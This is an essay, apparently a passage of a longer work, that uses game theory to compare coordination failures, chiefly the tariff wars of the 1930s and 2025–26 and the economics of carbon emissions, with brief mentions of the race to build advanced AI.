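# Trade breakdown, environmental damage, great-power war and loss of control over AI: how four failures of cooperation compare as threats to civilisation

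## How competition can leave every competitor worse off

A coordination failure, in the broad sense of the term, is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Nobody has to be foolish or malicious for one to occur. Each state or firm does what serves it best given what its rivals are doing, and all of them end up worse off than an agreement would have left them. Some of the largest threats to long-run prosperity arise at least partly in this way. Six cases give a fair spread of them:

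- The tariff wars of the 1930s and of 2025–26 stand for a breakdown of world trade.
- Carbon emissions stand for environmental damage that states have not brought under control.
- The protection of the ozone layer stands for environmental damage that states largely headed off.
- The nuclear arms race stands for great-power war, in which the strongest states fight each other directly.
- The race to build advanced AI stands for loss of control over AI, a state of affairs in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.
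- The attempts of 2026 to slow that race stand for cooperation against the same threat, still in the making.

### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

Suppose ten households share a lake, and every week each one either dumps its rubbish in the lake or hauls it to a landfill. Hauling costs a household 3 in time and petrol, while each load dumped does damage worth 1 to all ten households, including the one that dumped it. Dumping saves a household 3 and does it only 1 of damage, so it dumps. The other 9 of damage falls on its neighbours. Economists call this 9 an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it and is not included in its price. When all ten households dump, each saves 3 but suffers 10 in damage.

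A clean lake is a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed to it. A household that keeps dumping while the other nine haul their rubbish away loses only 1, while each of the nine loses 4. The dumping household is free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) also uses a lakeside community, but adds that one can of rubbish may make no perceptible difference to the water. Each dumper can then truthfully say that their own can harmed nobody, even as the lake fills with rubbish.

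### The prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement

Game theorists usually study this problem with two players. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. It is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker in which two accomplices in separate cells can each stay silent ("cooperate" with the other) or confess ("defect").

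If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, that player gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, for instance with 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
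| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Whatever B does, A does better by defecting, and A can work this out without knowing anything about B's payoffs or character. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

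Trust does not solve the problem, because even if A is certain that B will cooperate, A still gets more by defecting (5 rather than 3). Changing the payoffs does solve it. Any fine above 2 for defecting makes cooperation A's better move whatever B does. A fine of 3, for example, reduces the 5 to 2 and the 1 to −2. A town council can impose such a fine on the households by the lake, but states have no council above them, so they mostly have to rely on penalties they can impose on each other.

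### The assurance game needs trust

The assurance game, or stag hunt, can look much the same from outside and calls for a different remedy. Two hunters can go after a stag together, or either can go off alone and hunt hare. The fable comes from Rousseau, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
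| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who expects the partner to turn up has no temptation to cheat, because a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who expects to be alone does better to hunt hare. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both stable outcomes, so two hunters can go on catching hares for years even though each would prefer the stag.

If the partner turns up with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is always worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when q is above 3/4. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose a hunt needs ten people, with the same payoffs, and each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to come. The chance that all nine come is about 63 per cent, which is below the threshold, so a careful hunter stays with hare. Information raises q, and it can come from inspections, open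 books, or a visible first step that would be hard to fake.

An onlooker often cannot tell which of these games two rivals are playing, because the rivals can act the same way in both. Two states may each build a weapon only because the other might have it, which is an assurance game, or because each wants an advantage even over a rival that held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Treating an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma wastes effort on penalties when inspections would have been enough. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because it leaves an agreement dependent on goodwill when each side gains by breaking it.

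### When the same rivals meet again

Rivals seldom meet only once, and repetition can do some of the work of a court. Let w be the weight that a player puts on the next round relative to this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. It can stand for patience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all; the mathematics is the same. Now suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma follow a harsh rule that game theorists call "grim": cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player compares two streams of payoffs:

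- Cooperating throughout gives R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − w).
- Defecting now gives T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperation holds if the total for cooperating is at least as large. Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T − wT + wP, and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, that is 2/4, or 1/2. A cheat gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later round. When w is 1/2, those later losses, weighted by w, are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. They add up to 2, so cheating and cooperating are worth the same. When w is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14.

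Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to defect can keep defecting forever, and that is also stable, however much they care about the future. But cooperation can start without an authority to initiate it. Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod and Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show how reciprocity can start in an uncooperative population and, once established, resist invasion by other strategies.

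Short horizons are the plainest way for all this to break down. A minister who expects to be out of office within the year, or a firm with a few months' cash, puts little weight on later rounds, and below 1/2 the threat of retaliation is too weak. A known last round is worse. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there; that leaves nothing to lose in the round before, and the reasoning runs back to the start. (Real players of long games mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds.)

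Hidden cheating delays the punishment. If a defection stays secret for one extra round, the cheat collects 5 twice before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes w² ≥ 1/2, so w must be at least about 0.71. If nobody ever discovers the cheating, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

Retaliation deters defection only if the loser is still able to retaliate. If one defection could win a lead so decisive that no rival could answer it, a player would weigh the value of that lead against the value of continued cooperation, R/(1 − w). Even with w at 0.9, a lead worth more than 30 is enough to break up a partnership that would otherwise have been safe by a wide margin. This can happen even if no such lead is possible, as long as the players believe it is.

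### One root or several

The idea that very different dangers share this cause is older than the AI race. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) begins with the nuclear arms race, citing two scientists who saw military power rising, security falling, and no technical solution. It then describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps the whole gain from it, close to +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, because the whole group shares it. Every herdsman reasons the same way and adds more animals, and together they ruin the pasture. Pollution is the same problem in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin's main target was population growth, and the coercive limits on childbearing that the essay called for have aged badly, but the pasture example is still used.

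Hardin thought that only private property or coercion from above could save a commons. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how people actually managed shared resources. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2009 economics award, which she shared, credits her with evidence on how associations of users make and enforce rules for common pools. In one comparison of irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 farmer-run systems performed well, a higher share than among government-run ones. Groups that lasted tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, members who monitored each other, and penalties that started very low and rose for repeat offenders. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group that used the grim rule in any of the cases they coded. Where users were strangers who could not communicate, however, the gloomy prediction held up well.

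People can often organise to prevent Hardin's "ruin", at least when they are neighbours. It is harder to say whether states can do so on a planetary scale, and writers on the subject have tended to be pessimistic. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" gives fourteen examples, from arms races to university degrees, and finds one pattern in most of them. One competitor gives up something of value to get ahead, the others have to follow, and everyone ends up with about the same rank as before but without the thing they gave up. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay assumes wholly selfish behaviour, and that 95 per cent selfishness would be enough to change the outlook. It would not be enough in a single round with the payoffs above, because a player who gives the other's payoff a twentieth of the weight of their own still values mutual cooperation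 at 3.15 and the temptation at 5. The objection is stronger in repeated play, where even a small chance that the other player is sincerely playing Tit for Tat can keep both cooperating until near the end.

More recent work applies the idea directly to states and AI companies. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) presents competition between sovereign states as the common obstacle to controlling fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats commons, arms races, bank runs and the AI race as one structure with five defining conditions. That seems too neat, because one of the conditions is that defecting is the best choice whatever the others do. This excludes assurance games, and a bank run is normally an assurance game because a depositor who expects the others to leave their money in does best to leave it in too. It is safer to treat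 the cases as one family and check the payoffs in each.

Competition that hurts the competitors can still benefit others. Two bakeries that keep undercutting each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers get cheaper bread, and "cooperation" between the bakers would be a price-fixing cartel. Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people who seek their own gain often serve the public as well, accurately describes much of ordinary commerce. Hardin objected only to the assumption that it always holds. Smith's idea fails when the rivalry harms people outside it, or when, as in an arms race, there are no customers to benefit.

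### Grades of harm, and four yardsticks

Coordination failures can do anything from lowering national income by a few points to ending humanity, so it helps to separate three grades of harm. A setback is a loss, however large, that leaves the world with the people and institutions it needs to rebuild. The influenza of 1918–20, which killed 50 million people by Bess's figure, was a setback in this sense. A civilisational collapse is a lasting, worldwide loss of most population, production and government. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's long-run prospects.

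Either of the last two can happen without the other. Survivors of a collapse might rebuild over centuries, in which case it was not existential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be existential even if every city were still standing. Bess instead uses a five-step scale, from the loss of one city to the death of all life on Earth. It ranks physical destruction well but has no step for that kind of tyranny.

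The threats can be compared on four measures. Likelihood is the most obvious and perhaps the hardest to judge from history. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020) describes two camps among people who work on catastrophic risks. Pessimists point to the near misses and reckless decisions in the nuclear record, while optimists point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. According to Buck, the pessimists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent and the optimists at 1 to 10 per cent.

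Permanence is whether the world could undo the damage, and how long that would take. The structure of the incentives covers which game the parties are in, how much weight they put on the future, how soon they would notice cheating, and whether any of them believes there is a prize that would end the game. Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce the problem; people who choose between causes often score it alongside importance and neglectedness. It depends on the structure of the incentives but is distinct from it. For example, a year of diplomacy may resolve a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is easy to detect and punish, but may not resolve an assurance game among two hundred governments that distrust each other.

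## The tariff wars of the 1930s and of 2025–26

A tariff is a tax on imports. The government that imposes it keeps the revenue, but foreigners can end up paying part of the tax. That gives governments a reason to tax each other's goods even when free trade would leave them all better off.

### Why one tariff can pay when two do not

Suppose country A buys 100 shiploads of wheat a year from country B at a price of 10 each, and A buys enough to move the world price. A then charges a tariff of 4 on each shipload. A's buyers cut back, and B's farmers have to accept less for what they still sell. If a change of 1 in the price changes both A's demand and B's supply by 10 shiploads, trade falls to 80 shiploads. A's buyers now pay 12 and B's farmers receive 8.

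A's government collects 4 × 80 = 320. Half of that comes from A's own buyers, who pay 2 more per shipload, and half from B's farmers, who receive 2 less. A loses 20 because its buyers go without 20 shiploads that were worth, on average, 1 more to them than the old price. A therefore gains the 160 from B's farmers minus this 20, or 140. B loses the 160 and another 20 on the wheat its farmers no longer sell, or 180. Economists say that A has improved its terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to that of its imports.

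B can do the same with the cloth it buys from A. If the cloth market has the same numbers, the gains and losses look like this, with A's first:

| | B charges no tariff | B charges a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges no tariff** | 0, 0 | −180, 140 |
| **A charges a tariff** | 140, −180 | −40, −40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which imposing a tariff is defecting. When both countries impose tariffs, their gains cancel out, leaving only the loss of trade. If they face this choice every year and would each respond to a tariff with permanent tariffs, free trade can last as long as each country values a gain next year at least 0.78 times as much as the same gain this year.

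A country too small to move world prices has no such temptation, because its own buyers pay the whole tariff. Small countries charge tariffs anyway, probably in large part because of lobbying. Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs* that a few firms that compete with imports each gain a lot from protection, while millions of consumers each lose a little and leave it to others to object. The case for some tariffs is stronger. French cotton spinners became competitive after the Napoleonic Wars had temporarily sheltered them from British rivals. Even then, Ossa and Redding argue, a subsidy usually achieves the same goal with less damage, because it doesn't raise prices for buyers.

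### What a full tariff war would cost

Ralph Ossa's 2014 model, which Ossa and Redding summarise, estimates the tariffs governments would choose if nothing held them back. It assumes that governments want better terms of trade, more profits for their own firms and favours for influential industries. A country acting alone would set tariffs averaging about 62 per cent. If every country did the same, the average would be about 63 per cent, so retaliation hardly changes the tariffs each government would choose. Negotiating from there to near-free trade would raise welfare by up to 3.6 per cent on average.

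In *The Cost of a Global Tariff War*, Lashkaripour (2021) applied a faster method to more than 40 countries and 56 industries, and estimated that a global tariff war would cut the average country's real GDP by 2.8 per cent. The total loss in 2014 would have been $1.7 trillion, about the size of South Korea's economy. This was more than double the loss in 2000, partly because factories had come to rely on imported parts. The losses would be very uneven. Estonia, where imported inputs are worth 30 per cent of national output, would lose 10 per cent of its GDP, while Norway, which mainly exports raw materials, could gain.

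The temptation may be weaker than Ossa's figures suggest. Pujolas and Rossbach (2026), in *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism*, account for how a tariff on one country shifts trade with all the others. They find that the best American tariff on each of the 15 largest US trading partners averages only 9.5 per cent, even if the partner does not retaliate. If the partner matches the tariff, nearly all the gain disappears.

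The damage is also limited. Ending all foreign trade would cost the United States between 2 and 8 per cent of GDP, according to estimates that Ossa and Redding cite. Historical estimates are similar. The American embargo on international shipping in 1808 cost about 5 per cent of GDP, and the opening of Japan in the nineteenth century raised its GDP by at most 8 or 9 per cent. These figures measure a one-time change in the level of income. The long-run loss would probably be larger, because trade also spreads ideas and encourages investment. Small countries would lose more than big ones, but the result would still be a setback rather than a collapse.

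### The slump, the gold standard and Smoot-Hawley

Most large economies in the late 1920s were on the gold standard, under which a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. If gold flowed out, the central bank had to raise interest rates to draw it back, even in a recession. The system that governments had rebuilt after the First World War was fragile. About 60 per cent of the gold was in the United States and France, and in 1928 both countries adopted policies that pulled in more of it, which forced other countries to tighten credit. The slowdown that began in many countries in 1928–29 had become a depression by 1930–31.

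The Smoot-Hawley tariff, which gave the period its bad name, looks more like the result of lobbying than a calculated attempt to improve America's terms of trade. Farm incomes had been low throughout the 1920s, and Herbert Hoover won the 1928 presidential election on a platform that promised farmers higher tariffs. A House committee under Willis Hawley began hearings in January 1929, months before the slump, but its bill did more for industry than for farmers. In the Senate, where Reed Smoot managed the bill, members traded votes for duties on each other's products. Hoover signed the tariff on 17 June 1930, and it raised the average duty on taxable imports from 40 to 47 per cent.

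Thirty-five countries and colonies had protested against the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill by the autumn of 1929, and several later retaliated. Many had promised to charge all their trading partners the same duties, so they targeted goods that came mostly from America. Italy raised its duties on cars by between 100 and 167 per cent. Spain targeted cars, tyres, sewing machines and razor blades. Canada, which sent 43 per cent of its exports to the United States, put extra duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of American exports to Canada, and raised more duties after an election marked by anti-American feeling. These details come from *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021).

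### The panic of 1931

The trading system broke down with a financial crisis in the summer of 1931. Smoot-Hawley alone had not brought it down. According to *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009), relatively few countries raised their tariffs in late 1930 and early 1931. In the crisis, Austria's largest bank failed, and investors rushed to get their money out of Germany, which responded by restricting the purchase of foreign currency. These restrictions froze British banks' loans to German traders. Britain then began losing gold, and in September it left the gold standard and let the pound fall.

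As many as twenty other countries followed Britain off the gold standard. Their exports suddenly became cheaper, and the countries still on gold faced a rush of imports and further loss of gold. France put a 15 per cent surcharge on British goods. The Netherlands, which had traditionally favoured free trade, raised its duties by 25 per cent. In the sixteen months from September 1931, 23 countries raised their tariffs across the board, and 32 brought in import quotas, licences or bans.

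Eichengreen and Irwin argue that governments restricted imports mainly because they had run out of other tools. A country on gold could not cut interest rates, and the orthodoxy of the time ruled out budget deficits. It could wait for wages and prices to fall, which was slow and drove governments from office, or it could restrict imports. A country that left gold could cut interest rates instead. The tariff records mostly fit this account. Between 1928 and 1935, average tariffs rose noticeably in every country that stayed on gold without currency controls, and changed little in most of those that followed Britain off gold.

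Britain is the exception. It introduced a general tariff of 10 per cent in February 1932, when it no longer needed one to support employment. Eichengreen and Irwin put this down to the Conservative Party, which had wanted tariffs for decades, and to fears that the pound would fall too far. Some of the data are also thin. The comparison of import quotas, for example, covers only eight countries.

If they are right, the most damaging failure of cooperation in the 1930s was over monetary policy. A central bank that cut interest rates alone lost gold to the others, but if all of them had cut together, none need have lost any. That is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and in principle a conference could have solved it. But governments could not agree on what was wrong, so they left the gold standard one at a time over five years, and each departure put more pressure on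 those that remained.

### How much the tariffs mattered

The volume of world trade fell by 25 per cent between 1929 and 1933. Eichengreen and Irwin cite an estimate that trade barriers account for somewhat less than half of this fall. The slump accounts for much of the rest, because unemployed people buy fewer goods of all kinds, including imports. *Two Great Trade Collapses* (O'Rourke, 2017) shows that trade in manufactures fell by over 40 per cent and other trade by less than 7 per cent.

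Eichengreen (1986), in *The Political Economy of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, concluded that the tariff's direct effect on the American economy was small and probably expansionary, even after foreign retaliation, though popular histories often blame it for deepening the Depression. When prices are collapsing but wages and debts are not, a tax that pushes some prices back up can bring relief. If the tariff did serious harm, Eichengreen argued, it did so by weakening the international monetary system. Other economists have estimated a small loss, at most about 2 per cent of output. US imports fell by 41 per cent between the second quarter of 1930 and the third quarter of 1932, and Douglas Irwin calculated that they would have fallen by 32 per cent even if tariff rates had not changed.

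Mitchener and colleagues examined what retaliation did to American exports. They collected quarterly trade figures for 99 countries and compared US sales in each market with the level expected from that market's total imports that quarter, total US exports, and the usual trade between the two countries. This removes the effect of, for example, the slump in Canada, which reduced Canadian imports from all countries. US exports to countries that retaliated fell 28 to 33 per cent below the expected level. Exports to countries that had only protested fell by 15 to 22 per cent, so some of those countries were probably retaliating quietly. In the retaliators' markets, exports of the leading American products, especially cars, fell by a further 33 per cent.

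These findings are compatible. The retaliators accounted for 38 per cent of US trade and the protesters for another 43 per cent, so the losses come to roughly a fifth of American exports. But imports and exports together were worth less than a tenth of national income, so the lost exports were worth less than 2 per cent of it. The losses were disastrous for car makers but made up only a small part of the Depression. Retaliation also reduced the retaliators' own gains from trade by 8 to 17 per cent, though this was a much smaller share of their income.

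### Repair

Governments began to lower trade barriers during the Depression. In 1934, a year after the United States left the gold standard, Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president cut tariffs in return for cuts abroad. Exporters now stood to gain from lower American duties, so they had a reason to lobby against the firms that wanted protection. When the last countries on gold devalued in 1936, several began to remove barriers within weeks. France cut its tariffs by 15 to 20 per cent, and Switzerland cut many of its tariffs by more than half.

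Average US duties on all imports, including untaxed ones, peaked at nearly 17.8 per cent after Smoot-Hawley. They fell to 7.9 per cent by 1947, according to *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026). That year governments created the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which later became the World Trade Organization. Its two main principles are reciprocity, under which countries exchange tariff cuts of equal value, and non-discrimination, under which a country charges all members the same duty on the same product.

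Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger have shown why, in theory, these principles work. If two countries make matching tariff cuts, world prices barely change. Neither government gains or loses on its terms of trade, so the temptation in the wheat example disappears. Non-discrimination protects other countries, because two countries that cut tariffs only for each other draw trade away from a third. In a model of the GATT negotiations that ended in the 1990s, allowing such cuts would have wiped out the whole gain from the negotiations.

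By the mid-2010s the average US tariff was below 2 per cent. But the system depended on the strongest country's willingness to follow rules. Ossa and Redding describe a theory of when that willingness ends. In this theory, a dominant country accepts rules to persuade weaker ones to open their markets. As its lead shrinks, it may do better by bargaining with each of them separately.

### The American tariffs of 2025–26

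The United States raised tariffs mostly on China in 2018–19 and on nearly every country in 2025. President Trump announced the largest set that April, on what he called "Liberation Day", using a law meant for national emergencies. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in February 2026, though other tariffs stayed in place (McClelland and Wong, *TPC Tariff Tracker*, 2026). The administration replaced them with a temporary worldwide tariff, and when that expired in July it imposed new tariffs on more than 80 countries, according to ABC News' *What Trump's sweeping new tariffs mean for your wallet* (2026).

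On 25 November 2026 the Trump administration proposed further duties of 15 to 35 per cent on China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries, which could cover about three-fifths of US imports. They would probably start in February or March, after a hearing in late January, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). The trade truce between the United States and China expires before that, on 10 January. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November after a campaign in which tariffs were unpopular, but Trump can veto any repeal.

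Anyone who looks up the average US tariff will find several different answers:

| Average US tariff | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | December 2025 | Duties divided by the value of that month's imports (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal) |
| 12.5% | December 2025 | The same, but using the mix of goods imported in 2024 (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal) |
| 19.5% | 1 January 2026 | Official rates for each product, with a simple average within each sector (Pujolas and Rossbach) |

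Part of the gap comes from trade that no longer happens. Suppose a country imports shoes worth 50 and toys worth 50, then puts a 20 per cent tariff only on toys. If toy imports fall to 25, it collects 5 on total imports of 75, an average of 6.7 per cent. With the old mix of goods, the average would be 10 per cent. A tariff high enough to stop all toy imports would reduce the average on actual imports to zero.

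The rest comes from the difference between official rates and what importers pay. Importers often paid the old rate on goods already at sea, some products were exempt, and most Canadian and Mexican goods could enter duty-free under an existing trade agreement if they met its conditions. In December 2025, 57 per cent of US imports entered duty-free.

By late November 2026 the average US tariff was about 12 per cent. The Tax Foundation, a conservative-leaning research group, expected the new duties to bring it closer to the earlier level of above 14 per cent (Rainey, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expected them to add 1.4 percentage points, according to Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026), which also reports that the government has had to refund nearly half of its tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year because of the Supreme Court's ruling.

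### What the tariffs have cost

In the wheat example, the foreign seller paid half the tariff, but Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that American importers paid about 90 per cent of the 2025 tariffs, with a plausible range of 80 to 100 per cent. The Tax Foundation cites estimates of 86 to 95 per cent from central banks and others. If foreigners pay only a tenth, the United States gets little of the gain that makes a tariff tempting in theory.

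The net cost to the American economy has been small. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate an effect between a loss of 0.13 per cent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 per cent. The new taxes came to 0.8 per cent of GDP, but most of that money stayed in the country, moving from buyers to the Treasury and to protected producers. Buyers therefore lost more than the net figure suggests. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026) cites the Tax Foundation's estimate that the tariffs cost each household about $1,000 in 2025 and $820 in 2026, and reports that the promised boom in manufacturing has not arrived.

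Pujolas and Rossbach use a long-run model and estimate larger losses, of $110 billion a year for the United States (a little under 0.4 per cent of its GDP) and $394 billion for the rest of the world. The combined loss is less than a third of the $1.7 trillion that Lashkaripour estimates for a full tariff war, even before adjusting for inflation.

Both models treat the tariffs as settled, so they probably leave out the effect of uncertainty. Trump has changed the tariffs more than 50 times since returning to office. A firm that doesn't know next year's tariff may put off building a factory, and unlike a tariff, uncertainty brings in no revenue.

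Trade has also split along political lines, though less neatly than the figures for direct imports suggest. China's share of US imports fell from 23 per cent in December 2017 to 7 per cent in December 2025. Much of that trade moved to third countries that themselves buy parts from China, so American firms still depend indirectly on Chinese suppliers. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found no sign that the tariffs had shifted American purchases towards traditional allies.

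### Why most partners did not retaliate

Given the payoffs in the tariff table, a country that faces a tariff should impose one in return, because that reduces its loss from 180 to 40. Most countries did not do this in 2025. China retaliated heavily and Canada to some extent, but most US exports to other countries have faced no retaliatory tariffs. The limited retaliation made a large difference to the cost. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that the United States would have lost 0.34 per cent of its real income if every country had responded in kind.

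Nobody has fully established why governments held back from retaliating, but several explanations fit what happened. One is that they feared losing the deals Trump offered dozens of countries, which set lower tariffs than the severe ones he had first threatened. Another is that a small country's retaliatory tariffs would have taxed its own consumers without changing world prices.

Free-riding probably played a part too. In Pujolas and Rossbach's model, coordinated retaliation by many partners does serious damage to the United States. Each partner would benefit if the threat of that damage brought American tariffs down, but each would rather the others retaliated. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is itself a public good, so the "grim" strategy is harder to carry out among dozens of governments than between two players.

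China was in a stronger position than most countries because it could restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers find hard to replace, as well as impose tariffs. It did both in 2025 and reached a truce with Washington the same year. Canada has fared worse. In September 2026 Trump banned some imports from Canada. Brazil's talks with the United States have stalled, and the November proposals include extra duties on Brazilian sugar and aircraft. Brazil's government has threatened to retaliate but says it will go on negotiating.

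### Whether the others can keep cooperating

Despite a common worry, free trade among other countries may be about as easy to sustain without the United States, which bought 13.8 per cent of the world's imports in 2024. *Falling Dominoes?* (Bonadio, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2026) tests this with a model of the EU, China and 40 other countries. In its main scenario, the United States stops trading altogether, which is far more drastic than anything it has done. Each remaining country needs almost the same patience with or without the United States for free trade to hold when the punishment for cheating is a tariff war.

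The reason is easiest to see in a simple version of the model with one industry and a fixed workforce. A country's most profitable tariff is then

t = 1 / [e(1 − s)]

where e measures how readily buyers switch to other countries' goods when prices rise, and s is the share of its customers' spending that goes on its goods, averaged so that bigger customers count for more. For most countries s is small. Take e = 5 and s = 0.02, purely as an illustration, and the best tariff is 20.4 per cent. If losing the American market raised s by half, to 0.03, the best tariff would be 20.6 per cent. The temptation to cheat hardly changes, and neither do the gains from cooperating. (Even a tiny country has a positive best tariff here, because the model treats each country's goods as distinct, which gives every exporter some power over prices.)

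This is good evidence that the remaining countries have about as much reason to cooperate as before, but weaker evidence that they will. Bonadio and colleagues compare one settled state of the world with another, and the danger may lie in the transition, when Chinese goods that used to go to America arrive in Europe and producers there demand protection. Moreover, the system of the 1930s broke down because banks failed, not because any country's most profitable tariff had changed.

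### When a crisis comes on top

The world economy in 2026 is under strain from a war as well as from tariffs, and their effects are easy to confuse. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that global growth would slow from 3.5 per cent in 2025 to 3.1 per cent in 2026, slightly above the 3.0 per cent it had forecast in July. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) attributes the strain mainly to energy prices, which have soared since the United States went to war with Iran. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average $95.74 a barrel this year.

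The forecast combines the effects of the tariffs and the war, so the drop of 0.4 points does not measure either one alone. The timing suggests that tariffs account for the smaller part, since the United States had already raised them sharply in 2025, when the world economy grew faster. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that heavy investment in AI has offset much of the energy shock. The November tariff proposals include exemptions for the Taiwanese and South Korean chips on which that investment depends.

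World trade fell by 18 per cent in the first year of the 2008 financial crisis, against 8 per cent in the first year of the Depression. The fall was steeper largely because factory goods, which people stop buying quickly in a recession, had become a much bigger share of trade. Yet O'Rourke finds that protection was far milder than in the 1930s, and trade recovered relatively quickly. Eichengreen and Irwin's account of 1931 suggests one reason, which is that most large economies could by then cut interest rates without worrying about gold.

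The world has recently come through a financial crisis and a tariff war, but at separate times. On the estimates above, tariffs alone would reduce the average country's output by a few per cent even if every government imposed them. The 1930s were worse because the two came together. The crisis drove governments to restrict trade, and the restrictions made it harder for countries with foreign debts to earn the money to repay them. The restrictions also shifted Britain's trade towards its empire, with political consequences that O'Rourke calls dangerous. The IMF is already warning about rising debt in poorer countries. A government that owes a lot abroad and cannot safely cut interest rates is in much the same position as one on the gold standard in 1931, and would have the same reasons to close its markets.

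## Carbon emissions and the Paris Agreement

Burning coal, oil and gas costs too little, because the price of the fuel leaves out the harm that the carbon dioxide does. This is the opposite of the problem with a tariff, which makes trade cost more than it should. Governments have negotiated over carbon emissions since the early 1990s and have so far slowed their growth without clearly ending it.

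### Why countries emit too much

Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread over the whole world. A cement works that pays nothing for its emissions will release another tonne whenever that saves it any money. If it saves $30, the owner is $30 richer and the world as a whole is $170 poorer. Cement is also cheaper than it would be if the works paid for the damage, so builders use more of it. A tax of $200 a tonne would correct both problems. The works would make every cut that cost less than $200 a tonne and pay the tax on whatever it still emitted.

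The government that could impose this tax has a similar problem. If its country bears a tenth of the $200 of damage done by each tonne, the country gains only from cuts that cost less than $20 a tonne, even though the world would gain from any cut that costs less than $200.

| Cost of cutting one tonne | Net gain to the country that pays | Net gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $190 |
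| $80 | −$60 | $120 |
| $300 | −$280 | −$100 |

Cuts that cost between $20 and $200 create a prisoner's dilemma. If ten such countries each make one cut at $80, each avoids $200 of damage and gains $120 overall. But a country that makes no cut while the other nine do gains $180, so none of them makes the cut.

Big economies bear a larger share of the damage, so they have more reason to act. The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* uses the same figure of $200 in damage per tonne and puts the American share at about $40. It estimates that the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy, cost roughly $80 per tonne avoided. On those figures, Americans lost a net $40 on each tonne and the rest of the world gained $160.

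Increases elsewhere also offset part of one country's emissions cuts, which economists call carbon leakage. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) describe how a carbon tax in one country reduces its demand for oil and gas, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more.

### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

The $200 in the example stands for the social cost of carbon, which is the total damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, now and in the future, expressed in today's money. A government can use it to set a carbon tax or to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. American governments have used very different values, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025):

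| US official estimate | Value per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, for emissions in 2030 | $50 | Worldwide | 2.5% |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | United States only | 7% to 3% |
| 2023, for emissions in 2030 | $140 to $380 | Worldwide | 2.5% to 1.5% |

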